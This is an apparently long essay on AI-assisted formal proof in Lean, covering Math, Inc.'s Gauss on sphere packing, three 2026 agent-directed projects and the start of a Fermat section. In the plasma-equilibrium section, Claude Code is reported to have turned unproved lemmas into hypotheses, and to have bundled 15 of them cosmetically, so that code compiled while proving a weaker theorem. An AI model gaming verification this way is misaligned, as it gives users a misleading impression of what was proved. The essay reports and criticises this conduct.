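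The blueprint gave a bound of e^(−2πiz) for φ₀, which grows exponentially as z moves upwards. Buzzard took this to mean that φ₀ grew too, in which case the integral would diverge. But the exponent had the wrong sign. The correct bound, e^(2πiz), makes φ₀(i/ε) at most a constant times e^(−2π/ε), which shrinks faster than any power of ε. The contour approaches 1 vertically, so the integrand tends to zero there. Lee found the same error in the published paper and proposed a fix. The error did not affect the theorem, because the printed bound was true but too weak to be useful.

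By July 2025, people had a good idea of how to do the proof but didn't have the Lean code. Mario Carneiro proposed cutting off the corner near 1 and letting the cut shrink. Junyan Xu had already suggested moving the contour slightly inside the region, finding an antiderivative there and taking a limit. Macbeth had her own trick and offered to write it up.

Gauss supplied the proof. Hariharan and colleagues describe its argument as a deformation over a wedge-shaped set, based on the Poincaré lemma. Here the lemma gives an antiderivative on a region without holes, so an integral depends only on where the path starts and ends. Xu had suggested something close to this, though nothing shows whether Gauss had seen the thread. Gauss proved the result only for the shapes the project needed, and the team hopes to extend it to a broader class of contours.

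Gauss may have solved this problem before the five-day run. In autumn 2025, Math, Inc. told the team that an earlier version of Gauss had filled 30 `sorry`s, including a version of a contour integral that had delayed the team for months. The Sphere Packing Project does not identify the integral, but the description fits this one.

### The five-day run

Gauss started from a saved version of the team's repository, a commit that Poiroux identified in Hariharan's thread. Five days later it had a complete proof with no `sorry`, and the project had grown from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. Later compression and refactoring reduced it to 60,000.

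Hariharan's thread *Weekly Packathons @ CMU* (2025), which he used to organise working sessions, lists other gaps besides the contour among its topics for January 2026. Mathlib had Poisson summation for the integers, but the Cohn–Elkies bound needs it for lattices in higher dimensions. The team still had to show that several integrals converged and that periodic packings come arbitrarily close to the best density. They also needed to turn rapidly decreasing functions of one variable into rapidly decreasing functions on eight-dimensional space, which is harder than it sounds because every higher derivative has to decrease rapidly too. Gauss had to prove these results or find a way round them, along with the two inequalities.

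According to Math, Inc., the human team estimated that finishing the eight-dimensional case with existing tools would have taken another six months. It is fairer to compare the five days with this estimate than with the project's whole history, because the estimate covers the same remaining work. It is still an estimate, though, and the five days measure only elapsed time. Anand Rao Tadipatri asked on Zulip how long the run had taken and how far Math, Inc. had parallelised it. Poiroux answered only the first question, so how much computing the result took is unknown.

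The definitions and main design of the starting code were human, but some of its 20,000 lines may well have come from a machine. The team had been receiving contributions from Gauss and from Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, since late 2025. In his thread *PRs* (2025), Hariharan thanked the people running these systems but asked them to check first whether someone was already working on a file, because two contributions had duplicated existing work.

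Poiroux told Scientific American, in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, that his company had tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test and that the complete result "totally surprised" them. It also surprised the human team, who had not heard from Math, Inc. for more than two months.

### Questions on Zulip

Eric Wieser, a Lean developer, asked what people had done during the run. Poiroux replied that a person had asked Gauss to upgrade the code to Lean 4.28.0, to convert the files to Lean's new module system and to correct `norm_numI`, without telling it how. These were software maintenance requests, and people gave no mathematical hints and made no changes to the blueprint. They intervened far less than they had for the strong prime number theorem. Wieser also asked who had reconciled Gauss's code with changes the team had made in the meantime. Poiroux had done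 it himself, and he apologised for doing it badly.

Buzzard asked whether Gauss had needed to make any new definitions or people had supplied all the key ones. Birkbeck thought people had supplied them. He could not easily check about 50,000 lines by hand, so he had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a list of new definitions. It found 161. Those he looked at were mostly basic, such as a name for the right half of the complex plane. The width of a cusp, which measures how often a modular form repeats near the edge of its domain, was more substantial, but Mathlib already had a more general version.

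Codex did the count and Birkbeck only skimmed the results, so it could be wrong, but it agrees with what the team knew about its own code. In September 2025 Buzzard had doubted that systems like Gauss could handle definitions. The eight-dimensional run did little to settle whether they can, because the difficult definitions were already in place before it began.

Finally, Wieser asked for a history of the code. Poiroux gave the starting commit but said he could share nothing more. As a compromise, Wieser suggested one commit with all of Gauss's changes followed by another with Poiroux's, so that readers could at least tell the two apart. Anyone can compare the starting code with the finished proof, but outsiders have only Poiroux's word for what happened in between. They cannot see how often Gauss failed, which approaches it abandoned or what people typed during the five days. Even the human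 team, who had the finished code, were still working out how closely Gauss's proof followed their blueprint when they wrote their paper.

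## How the sphere packing result was announced, and the 24-dimensional case

Sidharth Hariharan and his team spent about two months thinking Math, Inc. had lost interest in their eight-dimensional proof. They learned that Gauss had finished it more than three weeks before the announcement on 23 February 2026. Eric Wieser put his questions to the company within an hour of the announcement.

### Two months of silence

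Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. contacted the team in autumn 2025, soon after Harmonic did. He and his colleagues began submitting the proofs Gauss had already found for the 30 `sorry`s, but they never submitted all of them, and at some point they stopped writing to the team. Poiroux later told Scientific American that the company was too small to both improve its system and help with the project, so it concentrated on the system.

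The team kept looking for help from AI. At a conference in Bologna in December, Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska openly invited AI companies to help. They had also planned a public test of formalisation systems, but postponed it because only one company could take part. Soon afterwards Cameron Freer, a research scientist at MIT, sent 36 contributions in a few weeks, using Lean instructions he had written for Anthropic's model Claude. Because the team had sought AI help, the dispute that followed was not about whether machines should write the proofs.

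At 10 p.m. on 29 January, Jesse Han, Math, Inc.'s chief executive, emailed Hariharan to suggest coffee in Pittsburgh the next day. According to the Sphere Packing Project, Han opened the meeting by asking for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing eight dimensions first, and Han told him that Gauss had already done so. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), Jeremy Avigad recalls that his PhD student Hariharan appeared at his office door "looking pale".

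The team checked the code in a private repository and, once satisfied with it, agreed to a joint announcement. Avigad writes that several prominent members of the Lean community, including its maintainers, helped the team respond. By his account, people worried that the company might present the result as a success for AI alone, which would be unfair to a team of mostly early-career researchers who had put in almost two years of work. They also worried that the company might declare the project "done". Avigad thought this was the bigger danger, because nobody would then have much incentive to turn long, narrowly focused machine-written code into a library that others could use.

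Math, Inc. addressed both concerns, at least in what it published. It worked with the team on how to give credit, promised to help improve the code, and wrote on its own page that a formal proof that compiles "is not the end of the story". The team had not yet merged the proof by 26 February. According to Hariharan's thread, Martin Dvořák looked up the main theorem in the project's main branch that day and found `sorry` where the proof should be. Chris Birkbeck directed him to the pending submission that contained Gauss's code.

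### What the team lost and gained

"It was our project," Hariharan told Scientific American. His team had worked on it for two years, he said, and then Math, Inc. solved it. The team had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the formalisation.

They also lost the chance to finish first. In the abstract for a talk at the University of Cambridge in autumn 2025, Hariharan wrote that nobody had formalised work both as recent and as highly acclaimed as Viazovska's, and that doing so would be an important milestone. Math, Inc. now describes the result as the only formalisation of a Fields Medal-winning result from this century.

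On the other hand, they estimate that Gauss saved them six months of work. How much that helped depends on what they wanted from the project. Hariharan had started it to learn Viazovska's proof by formalising it, and having Gauss finish the formalisation does little for that purpose. Avigad goes further and calls the formalisation on its own "close to worthless", since nobody doubted the theorem.

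That seems too harsh. Hariharan had called completion a milestone before any company reached it, and Gauss's code included a general result about modular forms that Birkbeck wanted for Mathlib. On the technology forum Hacker News, one reader discussing Math, Inc.'s page added that sooner or later someone trying to formalise an undoubted theorem will find that it is false. But Avigad is right that most of the value for this team lay in understanding and reusable code, and a finished proof gave them only some of that.

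The repository was public, and the team had invited AI companies to help. But the project also let contributors reserve tasks, partly so that people would not duplicate each other's work, and Math, Inc. completed all the remaining tasks without telling the organisers. Avigad calls this "drive-by proving", a phrase he takes from Matt Ballard. He thinks the company wanted to show off its new system with a splashy result.

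Responding to the complaint about secrecy, Poiroux told Scientific American that in the excitement the company "didn't fully consider the consequences". He said he understood why outsiders might think it had kept its progress secret on purpose, and he promised more care in future. A shortage of staff may well explain why the company stopped submitting proofs in late 2025. It is a weaker excuse for not telling the team in January that a new version of Gauss was working on their project, since a short email would have been enough.

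He made a further concession in April as a co-author of the team's paper, in which Hariharan and colleagues write that Gauss took a more direct route to verification that did not completely fit the project's objectives. They attribute the scepticism about such systems to this initial mismatch, and hope that working together in public will lead companies to take the aims of large formalisation projects into account.

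### Twenty-four dimensions

In 24 dimensions, the densest packing centres its balls on the points of the Leech lattice. Like E8, this lattice has one point per unit of volume, but its closest points are 2 apart, so the balls can have radius 1. The density is the volume of one ball, π¹²/12!, or about 0.0019. Viazovska, Henry Cohn, Abhinav Kumar, Stephen Miller and Danylo Radchenko proved in 2016 that no packing is denser, about a week after Viazovska's eight-dimensional proof.

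They could work so fast because most of the method carried over. The Cohn–Elkies argument works in any dimension, and the new magic function has the same two-part construction. It must be zero or negative at distances of 2 or more, rather than √2 or more. This requires different modular forms, which lead to two new inequalities at the end.

Gauss took two weeks to formalise the 24-dimensional proof, according to Math, Inc. The maintainers recall that it finished while they were still checking the eight-dimensional code. Han had asked for their help with the 24-dimensional case, but Avigad writes that the company completed it without additional input from the team.

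Math, Inc. describes Gauss as "using only the original paper as input" and searching the literature by itself when needed. In Scientific American, Poiroux went further, saying that the company gave Gauss the paper and "nothing else". The magazine translated that article from German with AI help, so his exact words should not carry much weight. Taken literally, though, both descriptions suggest that Gauss had only the paper, Lean and Mathlib to build on.

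This is almost certainly not what happened. Avigad writes that the 24-dimensional result builds on the eight-dimensional one. Math, Inc.'s own figures point the same way, because it reports that the new case brought the total from 70,000 lines to about 200,000. The human team had also written its basic definitions for any dimension. This is their definition of the sphere packing constant:

```
def SpherePackingConstant (d : ℕ) : ℝ≥0∞ := ⨆ S : SpherePacking d, S.density
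```

Here ⨆ is Lean's symbol for a supremum, and setting d to 24 gives the quantity that the new theorem is about. The team had also stated the Cohn–Elkies bound for every d. The eight-dimensional development also contained the basic theory of the modular forms involved, higher-dimensional Poisson summation and the argument for the contour that touches the real line. People had written some of this and Gauss had written the rest. The 24-dimensional proof needs all of it in some form. Math, Inc. does not say in its announcement which parts Gauss reused.

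"Only the paper" most plausibly means that nobody wrote a blueprint or any Lean code specifically for the 24-dimensional proof. It was still a harder test than the eight-dimensional case, because Gauss had to split a journal article into lemmas by itself, whereas in eight dimensions people had already chosen many of the intermediate statements.

Gauss could draw on a detailed blueprint and a complete formal proof of a closely related theorem. Viazovska and her co-authors had a similar advantage in 2016, when they could adapt the existing eight-dimensional proof. The literature searches may have given Gauss more human work to use. Seewoo Lee's algebraic proof of the inequalities, which the team had adopted for eight dimensions, also covers 24 dimensions. Formalising a theorem with no closely related formal proof would test more directly what Gauss can do with only a paper.

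The maintainers describe their checks of the eight-dimensional code in detail, but not any checks of the 24-dimensional code. Scientific American reports only that someone has since verified it. The definition of the Leech lattice is an obvious place to look for a mistake, because it is much more complicated than that of E8.

If the theorem has the same form as the eight-dimensional one, however, such a mistake would be hard to miss. The theorem would equate the sphere packing constant in 24 dimensions with the density of a particular periodic packing. Cohn, Viazovska and their co-authors proved that the Leech packing is essentially the only periodic packing with the maximum density, so if Gauss had defined a different lattice, the equation would be false and the kernel would reject any attempted proof. A reader would mainly need to check the definitions of packing and density, which people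 had written.

### How many lines?

Published line counts for the sphere packing project range from 20,000 to 500,000. Poiroux gave about 120,000 for the 24-dimensional case, while EPFL, in *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026), gives more than 200,000 for the same case. The figures cover different things:

| Lines of code | What the source counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
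| about 20,000 | the project before the five-day run | Hariharan and colleagues |
| 80,000, later 60,000 | eight dimensions, before and after shortening | Hariharan and colleagues |
| 70,000 | the total before the 24-dimensional case | Math, Inc. |
| about 120,000 | 24 dimensions | Poiroux in Scientific American |
| about 200,000 | both cases, as released | Math, Inc. |
| over 200,000 | 24 dimensions | EPFL |
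| 500,000 | the largest size before refactoring | Math, Inc. |

Most of these figures agree once the 24-dimensional case is counted separately from the total. Adding Poiroux's 120,000 lines to the earlier 70,000 gives 190,000, close to the released total. EPFL seems to have attributed the total to the 24-dimensional case alone. The 70,000 may be the size of the eight-dimensional code partway through its reduction from 80,000 lines to 60,000.

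The 500,000-line figure is the size of the code before Math, Inc. had Gauss refactor it. The eight-dimensional case accounted for at most 80,000 lines, so most of the code must have come from the 24-dimensional case. Subtracting 70,000 lines for the eight-dimensional case from both totals suggests that the 24-dimensional code shrank by 70%, from about 430,000 lines to 130,000. The eight-dimensional code shrank by only a quarter.

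Line count is a poor measure of achievement, since it can fall so far without any change to the theorem. Even so, Math, Inc. lists the 200,000 lines as the next step up from its 25,000 for the strong prime number theorem, and writes that a "three-week effort" now reaches a scale that until recently took years. The three weeks cover Gauss's two runs, but the 200,000 lines include whatever remains of the code the team wrote before those runs.

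### Where the human work drops out

Math, Inc. credits people more fully for the sphere packing result than it did for the strong prime number theorem. It writes that it "helped" to verify the results, names all six leaders of the human team, and credits them with the blueprint and an extensive body of definitions and theorems. It leaves out the silence, and says that the two sides began collaborating in November 2025 and that the company then moved on to "a more ambitious goal". It also doesn't mention the human definitions when it discusses the 24-dimensional case.

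Readers can miss a credit even when it is given in full. Someone posted Math, Inc.'s page on Hacker News on 2 March, and the first commenter described the proof as "apparently formalized entirely autonomously". Another reader replied with a passage from Avigad's essay about the team's two years of preparation.

The maintainers call the result a human–AI collaboration, the first of its kind at this scale, and thank contributors "human and AI". This is generous, since the team did not know about the five-day run until it was over. It may also have been prudent, because being partners gave them a say in the announcement and entitled them to the company's help with the code.

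EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, had ties to both sides, since Viazovska is a professor there and Poiroux was a PhD student. The university mentions the human blueprint and calls Gauss's role "decisive", but says Gauss helped with "certain intermediate steps". This understates Gauss's contribution, because it proved everything that was still missing. AIhub's *Maryna Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) repeated EPFL's description on 27 April.

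In March, Live Science published *AI just verified a proof*, an opinion piece by Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath. The headline credits only AI, but in the text Yates calls the work a human–AI collaboration and explains that mathematicians first had to provide the blueprint and the right concepts.

Scientific American covers the human project at much greater length, but mostly as background. It reports that Hariharan's team had spent two years on a formalisation, and that Gauss then, in Poiroux's words, suddenly "output the entire formalized proof". It does not mention that Gauss had started from the team's code and blueprint.

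The omission can also affect research. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compares the structure of human and machine proofs in Lean, and counts the sphere packing code as one of three smaller "AI-written corpora". He cites Hariharan's team alongside Math, Inc., but the label still counts any human-written proofs in that code as machine proofs. This probably has little effect on his main results, because they rest on a much larger library from OpenAI.

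Hariharan's university, Carnegie Mellon, erred in the other direction in September with an article titled *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026). "Claimed" is unfair to Math, Inc., because Lean had accepted the eight-dimensional proof and Hariharan's team had checked it.

The second half of the headline is accurate. The team's joint paper first appeared as *A Milestone in Formalization* (2026), and its title now begins with "Progress in Formalizing". In an August talk, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (2026), Hariharan called one section "Canonising a Verification", which implies that the theorem is already verified and gives the remaining work a separate name. That work was still going on in late autumn, when Reservoir listed a new version of the project's code dated 25 November 2026.

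## Mathematicians directing AI agents themselves: three projects of 2026

In three projects of 2026, researchers ran the AI agents themselves and wrote up who did what. Math, Inc., by contrast, has not published what people typed while Gauss was working on sphere packing. Ilin supervised a formalisation in plasma physics on his own (*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, 2026). Liu, Zhou and colleagues worked on the effective Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, from a preprint that one of them had co-written (*Numina-Lean-Agent*, 2026). Zhang, Lee and Liu formalised much of the theory behind statistical learning (*AI4SLT*, 2026).

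| | Plasma equilibrium | Brascamp–Lieb | Statistical learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | 10,445 | over 8,000 | about 30,000 |
| Elapsed time | 10 days | under two weeks, on and off | not given |
| Human supervision | about 50 hours | not given | about 500 hours |
| Cost | $200 subscription | not given | not given |
| Source of the proof | Gemini | a preprint | textbooks |
| Main AI tools | Claude Code, Aristotle | Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Code |

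### A plasma and one supervisor

A plasma is a gas of charged particles. Its state is a function f(x, v), the density of particles at position x with velocity v. The particles collide, and they also create electric and magnetic fields that push them around. The Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau equations combine these effects. Vasily Ilin, a mathematician at the University of Washington, wanted to know what a plasma can look like when it has stopped changing. In a box with periodic boundaries, and under some smoothness and decay conditions, there is only one kind of answer. The particles fill the box evenly, the electric field is zero, the magnetic field is constant, and the velocities follow the bell-shaped Maxwellian distribution for some temperature T, where ρ is the density:

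f(x, v) = ρ/(2πT)^(3/2) · exp(−|v|²/2T)

The proof starts from entropy, which collisions raise unless the velocities at each point already follow a Maxwellian, whose density, drift and temperature may vary from point to point. Entropy cannot keep rising in a steady state, so every point must have such a distribution. Substituting this into the equations gives a polynomial in the velocity v that must vanish for every v. The cubic terms force the temperature to be the same everywhere, and the quadratic terms do the same for the drift. Maxwell's equations then rule out any drift or electric field. Ilin says that every step is classical and claims novelty only for combining them for the full system.

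On 28 February Ilin asked Gemini DeepThink, a reasoning model from Google DeepMind, what was known about these equilibria and whether they had to be Maxwellian. It produced the proof over five turns. Ilin checked it by hand and found nothing to correct, but he had to identify exactly which theorems it needed from the papers it cited.

The next day Ilin gave the proof to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Within hours it had written a file of over 1,000 lines with about 25 `sorry`s, and it estimated that the rest would take "multiple months". Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state the theorem, including the Landau operator that describes collisions, so Claude Code wrote them. It sent individual lemmas to Harmonic's prover Aristotle. Ilin wrote no code, but he read the key definitions and theorem statements, decided how to organise the proof, and suggested ideas when the agent was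 stuck.

From 8 March, much of the work ran in an automated loop that prompted Claude Code every ten minutes to criticise the code, prove more of it, collect Aristotle's results and clean up. For the criticism, the prompt asked Claude Code to act as a hostile reviewer trying to reject the formalisation. The loop ran 122 times and made progress overnight, but Ilin reports that the main breakthroughs came in sessions he guided.

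The $200 was the price of his Claude subscription. At Anthropic's developer prices, the same usage would have cost about $6,300, or $42,700 without the discount for text the model has already processed. He used Aristotle and Gemini for free.

### What went wrong, and who noticed

Claude Code's most persistent fault was turning unproved lemmas into assumptions. Suppose a proof that A implies B needs a lemma C. An agent that cannot prove C can add it as a hypothesis and prove instead that A and C together imply B. The code compiles with no `sorry` and no extra axioms, but the theorem is weaker, and in the extreme case the agent could assume B itself. By 4 March the main theorem had 42 hypotheses.

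Ilin objected repeatedly. He told Claude Code that if he needed a mathematical fact, "it should be a lemma with a sorry, not a hypothesis!" He then added this rule to the agent's standing instructions. The final theorem has 12 hypotheses. Part of the early reduction was cosmetic, since Claude Code bundled 15 hypotheses into a single structure without proving any of them. It later proved the bundled conditions for the electrical (Coulomb) force between particles. The collision term blows up like 1/|z| as the difference z between two velocities goes to zero, so Claude Code had to split each integral into one over a small ball around zero, where 1/|z| still has a finite integral in three dimensions, and one over the region outside, where f decays fast enough. This took about 4,000 lines and was the hardest part of the project.

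Aristotle caught another kind of error, false lemmas. Of 220 submissions, it proved 111 and disproved 28, and it returned most of the others with gaps. Ilin thinks the disproofs were arguably more valuable than the proofs because they exposed these errors early. Some of the false lemmas lacked a necessary hypothesis, and others gave too fast a decay rate for a function.

Sébastien Gouëzel, a Mathlib maintainer outside the project, caught the last error after Ilin announced the result on Zulip. The theorem required f to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Ilin had meant infinitely differentiable, a weaker condition, but the symbol ⊤ in Mathlib's `ContDiff ℝ ⊤` means analytic. The theorem was true but covered fewer plasmas than he had intended. The corrected version requires only three derivatives in velocity and two in position, so it covers more than he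 first intended.

Gouëzel had checked only one line and wondered how many other mistakes there were. He also suggested proving that the 12 hypotheses can all hold at once, since a theorem with contradictory hypotheses applies to nothing. Claude Code proved this using the Maxwellian as the example. Ilin concedes that similar mistakes could remain in other definitions, such as the Landau operator, until an expert audits them.

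### Ilin's table of AI roles

Ilin compares his project with eight others in a table sorted by length. It also gives each one a label for the AI's role, which is the more useful way to order them. Here is one example of each label:

| AI's role | Meaning | Example | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | people wrote all the code | bounds for Diophantine equations, in Isabelle | 20,000 |
| Minimal | people wrote nearly all of it | a stability result in particle physics | 1,600 |
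| `sorry` elimination | AI filled gaps in human code | Gauss on sphere packing | 181,000 |
| Collaboration | people and AI wrote code together | Brascamp–Lieb | about 8,000 |
| All code | AI wrote the code from people's prompts | plasma equilibrium | 10,000 |
| Fully autonomous | AI had only the problem statement | AxiomProver on Fel's conjecture, in algebra | 2,700 |

The labels distinguish writing all the code from working alone, which are often treated as the same in announcements. Ilin's agents wrote every line, but he doesn't call the project autonomous. All four projects labelled autonomous were under 5,000 lines.

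Some entries in the table are doubtful. Gauss's 181,000 lines are too many for the eight-dimensional proof and almost certainly include the 24-dimensional one, where people had left no `sorry`s to fill. The table also gives the Brascamp–Lieb project a team of 13, the number of authors on the paper, although only two experts worked on the formalisation. The labels cover only the Lean code, not who found the informal proof. A machine found it in Ilin's project, and people found it in the Brascamp–Lieb project.

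### Brascamp–Lieb: editing the plan

The volume of a solid object is at most the square root of the product of the areas of its three shadows, one along each axis. This is a simple case of the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, which bound an integral over a space using information about lower-dimensional projections of it. Each inequality contains a constant that depends on the projections and can be hard to estimate. In a November 2025 preprint, Weikun He and a co-author proved an "effective" version that gives an explicit upper bound on the constant.

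He then formalised it with a Lean expert and Numina-Lean-Agent. The agent is Claude Code connected to tools for searching Mathlib, testing Lean code and consulting other language models. Liu and colleagues found that when they asked Claude Code for the final theorem directly, it often chose a poor formulation and got stuck, so they had it work from a blueprint. The agent revised the blueprint whenever Lean showed that a step was wrong or too large. The two experts also edited the blueprint and wrote hints. The agent added about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own.

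The agent failed completely on one step because it could not convert between real numbers and nonnegative real numbers, which Lean treats as different types. This problem had little to do with the mathematics, and the agent finished the proof after the team reworked the plan so that the conversions came first. The agent also wrote long-winded code when it had to prove a whole lemma, and did better at filling small gaps in an argument that was already well organised.

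Liu and colleagues are proud that the agent could correct false statements. Their example is a lemma about spaces of dimension 0, where the inequality fails unless a parameter β is 0. The agent noticed this and added β = 0 as a hypothesis. Ilin spent days fighting the same kind of edit. Here it was harmless because the main theorem excludes dimension 0, but only someone who knows the theorem can tell whether an added hypothesis corrects a statement or weakens it.

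### Statistical learning: writing the instructions

Statistical learning theory asks how well a rule fitted to a sample will work beyond it. If the rule comes from a large class of functions, some function in that class may fit the sample well by luck, so the theory has to bound the largest chance fluctuation over the whole class. Zhang and colleagues formalised two standard tools for this. One says that a function f of independent Gaussian variables rarely strays far from its average. If f changes by at most L times the distance between its inputs, then

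P(|f(X) − E f(X)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−t²/2L²)

and the bound does not get worse as the number of variables grows. The other tool, Dudley's entropy integral, bounds the expected maximum of a random process by counting how many small balls it takes to cover the set that indexes it. From these they derived error rates for regression. In ordinary linear regression, for example, the average squared error is at most of order σ²r/n, where σ is the noise level, r the number of independent predictors and n the sample size.

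People surveyed Mathlib, chose the proof strategies and split the theorems into lemmas, and Claude Code wrote the proofs. Each task came in a document that contained the exact Lean statement, the names of useful lemmas, a detailed proof plan and some rules. About 70% of first attempts failed without such pointers, compared with about 15% with the full document.

One task took four versions of its document. The team had proved an inequality about entropy for very smooth functions and wanted to extend it to a larger class by taking limits. Their first plan appealed to "Fatou-type arguments". Fatou's lemma compares limits of integrals in the right way, but Mathlib's version requires nonnegative functions, and entropy involves t log t, which is negative between 0 and 1. The second version cited more lemmas but left this problem unsolved, and the third split off another part of the argument. People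 supplied the missing idea in the fourth version. Since t log t never falls below −1/e, adding a constant makes it nonnegative, and the constant cancels at the end. Claude Code then succeeded on the first attempt.

The team estimates that the AI proved about 15% of the library's statements alone and another 30% from a sketch. For 40%, people gave it a full proof in ordinary language, and the remaining 15% needed more direct human intervention.

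They also found three false statements that had survived several rounds of the AI checking its own work. Claude Code kept reporting `sorry` and proposing bigger rewrites until people constructed counterexamples. Lean had blocked the proofs, so the false statements wasted time but were never proved. Zhang and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to describe this danger as "a successful proof of a false statement".

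Their library also has extra hypotheses. For instance, the general theorems assume that certain maxima have finite averages. The team argues that textbooks wrongly leave such conditions out. That is fair for some of the conditions, but one is a continuity property that the team says should hold automatically, so by Ilin's standard it belongs in a lemma. The final theorem on linear regression has none of these technical conditions, so someone proved them for that case.

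### Where expertise was still needed

Ilin spent about 5 hours supervising the agents per 1,000 lines, compared with about 17 for Zhang and colleagues. Line counts are a crude basis for comparison, but the difference fits how they worked. Zhang's team wrote plans detailed enough to guide individual proof steps, while Ilin left the proofs to the agents and worked on the statement and the overall design.

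Ilin concludes that research-level formalisation is now open to mathematicians without deep Lean expertise. In early 2026 a person could avoid writing Lean, but each of the three projects still needed someone who knew it. Ilin's own project is mixed evidence for his conclusion, since his prompts show that he understood very well what a hypothesis does in Lean, and it took a Mathlib maintainer to find the error in the smoothness condition. The Brascamp–Lieb team had a Lean expert throughout, and Zhang's team had to know Mathlib well enough to name the lemmas each proof would use.

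### Ten hours of classes

By November the requirements had fallen a long way. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes how he came to formalise his own papers. He works on Banach lattices, spaces whose elements can be compared and have absolute values, as functions do. In autumn 2025 he took a Lean course taught by his friend Jaume de Dios Pont. He missed several lectures, skipped some homework and thinks he was probably the worst student in the class. He reckons about 10 hours of teaching was enough for him to later check with confidence that his papers had been formalised correctly. In February 2026 de Dios Pont suggested using language models for formalisation, and within a month they had formalised two joint papers in Lean.

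The original proof in the first project used a compactness argument that was extremely hard to formalise, as de Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Banach lattices and phase retrieval*. They worked with language models to find a more elementary proof, and published both.

The second project concerned phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal when a detector records only its size at each point. The mathematicians wanted to show that, near a particular signal, small measurement errors cause only small errors in the reconstruction. GPT-5.4 suggested a strategy for the main lemma but made mistakes in most of the execution. The mathematicians had worked on the problem for a long time and saw that the strategy was sound. They guided the model through the details and had a Lean proof in under 72 hours. Extending the result to more general cases took another six weeks, about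 as long as they would have needed by hand.

Taylor's ten hours therefore do not include a good deal of the help Taylor had. De Dios Pont had taught the course, and another collaborator, David Muñoz-Lahoz, had spent a month formalising a central theorem of their field without AI. De Dios Pont and colleagues call people with that experience essential to the project. Lukas Liehr, who had never used Lean before March 2026, is a better example of a beginner. Taylor reports that Liehr became fluent within weeks and has since produced several million lines of code. More than a dozen people in their field have now verified papers.

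In November the group published two guides for other mathematicians. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor give a basic set of prompts for papers under 150 pages, and report that the special workflows they needed in February and March are now largely unnecessary. Muñoz-Lahoz's *Autoformalize your Math* starts at a more basic level, with a chapter on using a terminal. The prompts are for papers that rely on nothing outside Mathlib, which is a serious restriction because research papers usually cite other research papers.

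A shared library is one way around this. Muñoz-Lahoz (2026), in *The Banach lattice Lean library*, describes one written mostly by language models under his close supervision. He asked for definitions and results in small steps so that the model would not make design decisions, which he says takes expertise in both Lean and Banach lattices. He generally did not read the proofs. He pointed the model towards the textbook proof that any identity built from sums, multiples, maxima and minima carries over from the real numbers to Banach lattices, but it surprised him by finding a more elementary proof that also covers a wider class of spaces.

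Authors still have to read the formal statements. Taylor's group practised by asking a model for two translations of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and trying to spot the wrong one. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a tool that helps by asking the author whenever a statement has more than one reading and leaving to the author any decision that could change what the paper claims. But Ilin found that an author's confidence is weak evidence that a statement is right.

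### What readers can check

All of these people are reporting on their own work, and they give readers very different amounts to check. Ilin published all 213 commits, the Gemini conversation and 229 prompts with timestamps, so anyone can look for Lean code in his prompts or trace how the number of hypotheses grew to 42 and then shrank. One of his charts counts 836 interactive prompts. The count of 229 excludes bare commands and automatic continuations, which presumably explains the difference. His 50 hours are an estimate, and readers cannot tell from any log how carefully he read a definition.

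Zhang and colleagues released their code and printed the four documents for the entropy task in full, so readers can see that the missing idea first appears in the last one. Their percentages are hard to reproduce because they kept about 60 such documents for a library of over 1,000 theorems and lemmas. This is especially true where the percentages depend on distinguishing a sketch from a full proof.

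The Brascamp–Lieb paper gives readers the least to check. It gives examples of the agent's behaviour but no record of the hints or of the experts' edits to the blueprint. The authors were still simplifying the code, so they printed only the statement of the main theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof.

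## Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026

Of the 100 theorems on Freek Wiedijk's list, a twenty-year-old benchmark for proof assistants, only Fermat's Last Theorem had no formal proof by the summer of 2026. Kevin Buzzard had a public grant to work on one until 2029. On 4 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised the whole proof in 11 days, working "largely autonomously". The code is public, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Readers can use both to work out most of what people contributed.

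### From a counterexample to a contradiction

Around 1637 Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap in it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. Claude followed a simplified account of the proof that Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor wrote the same year.

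It is enough to deal with the exponent 4 and the odd primes. For instance, a solution with exponent 15 is also a solution with exponent 5, because a¹⁵ = (a³)⁵. The exponents 3 and 4 have much older proofs, so suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. The proof uses these numbers to write down an elliptic curve, a type of cubic curve whose points can be added together. It is called the Frey curve:

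y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

The right-hand side is zero when x is 0, aᵖ or −bᵖ. The gaps between these values are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. Multiplying the squares of the gaps gives the curve's discriminant, up to a power of 2. In the best coordinates, the discriminant is (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸, so every odd prime in its factorisation has an exponent divisible by p. The rest of the proof shows that no such curve can exist.

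Exactly p² points on the curve, with complex coordinates, give zero when added to themselves p times. Their coordinates are algebraic numbers, and the symmetries of the algebraic numbers permute the points. Each symmetry acts on them as a 2 × 2 matrix modulo p, and together these matrices form the curve's mod p representation. The contradiction comes from three results:

- **Mazur.** Barry Mazur's work shows that the representation is irreducible, which means that no subgroup of p points stays in place under every symmetry.
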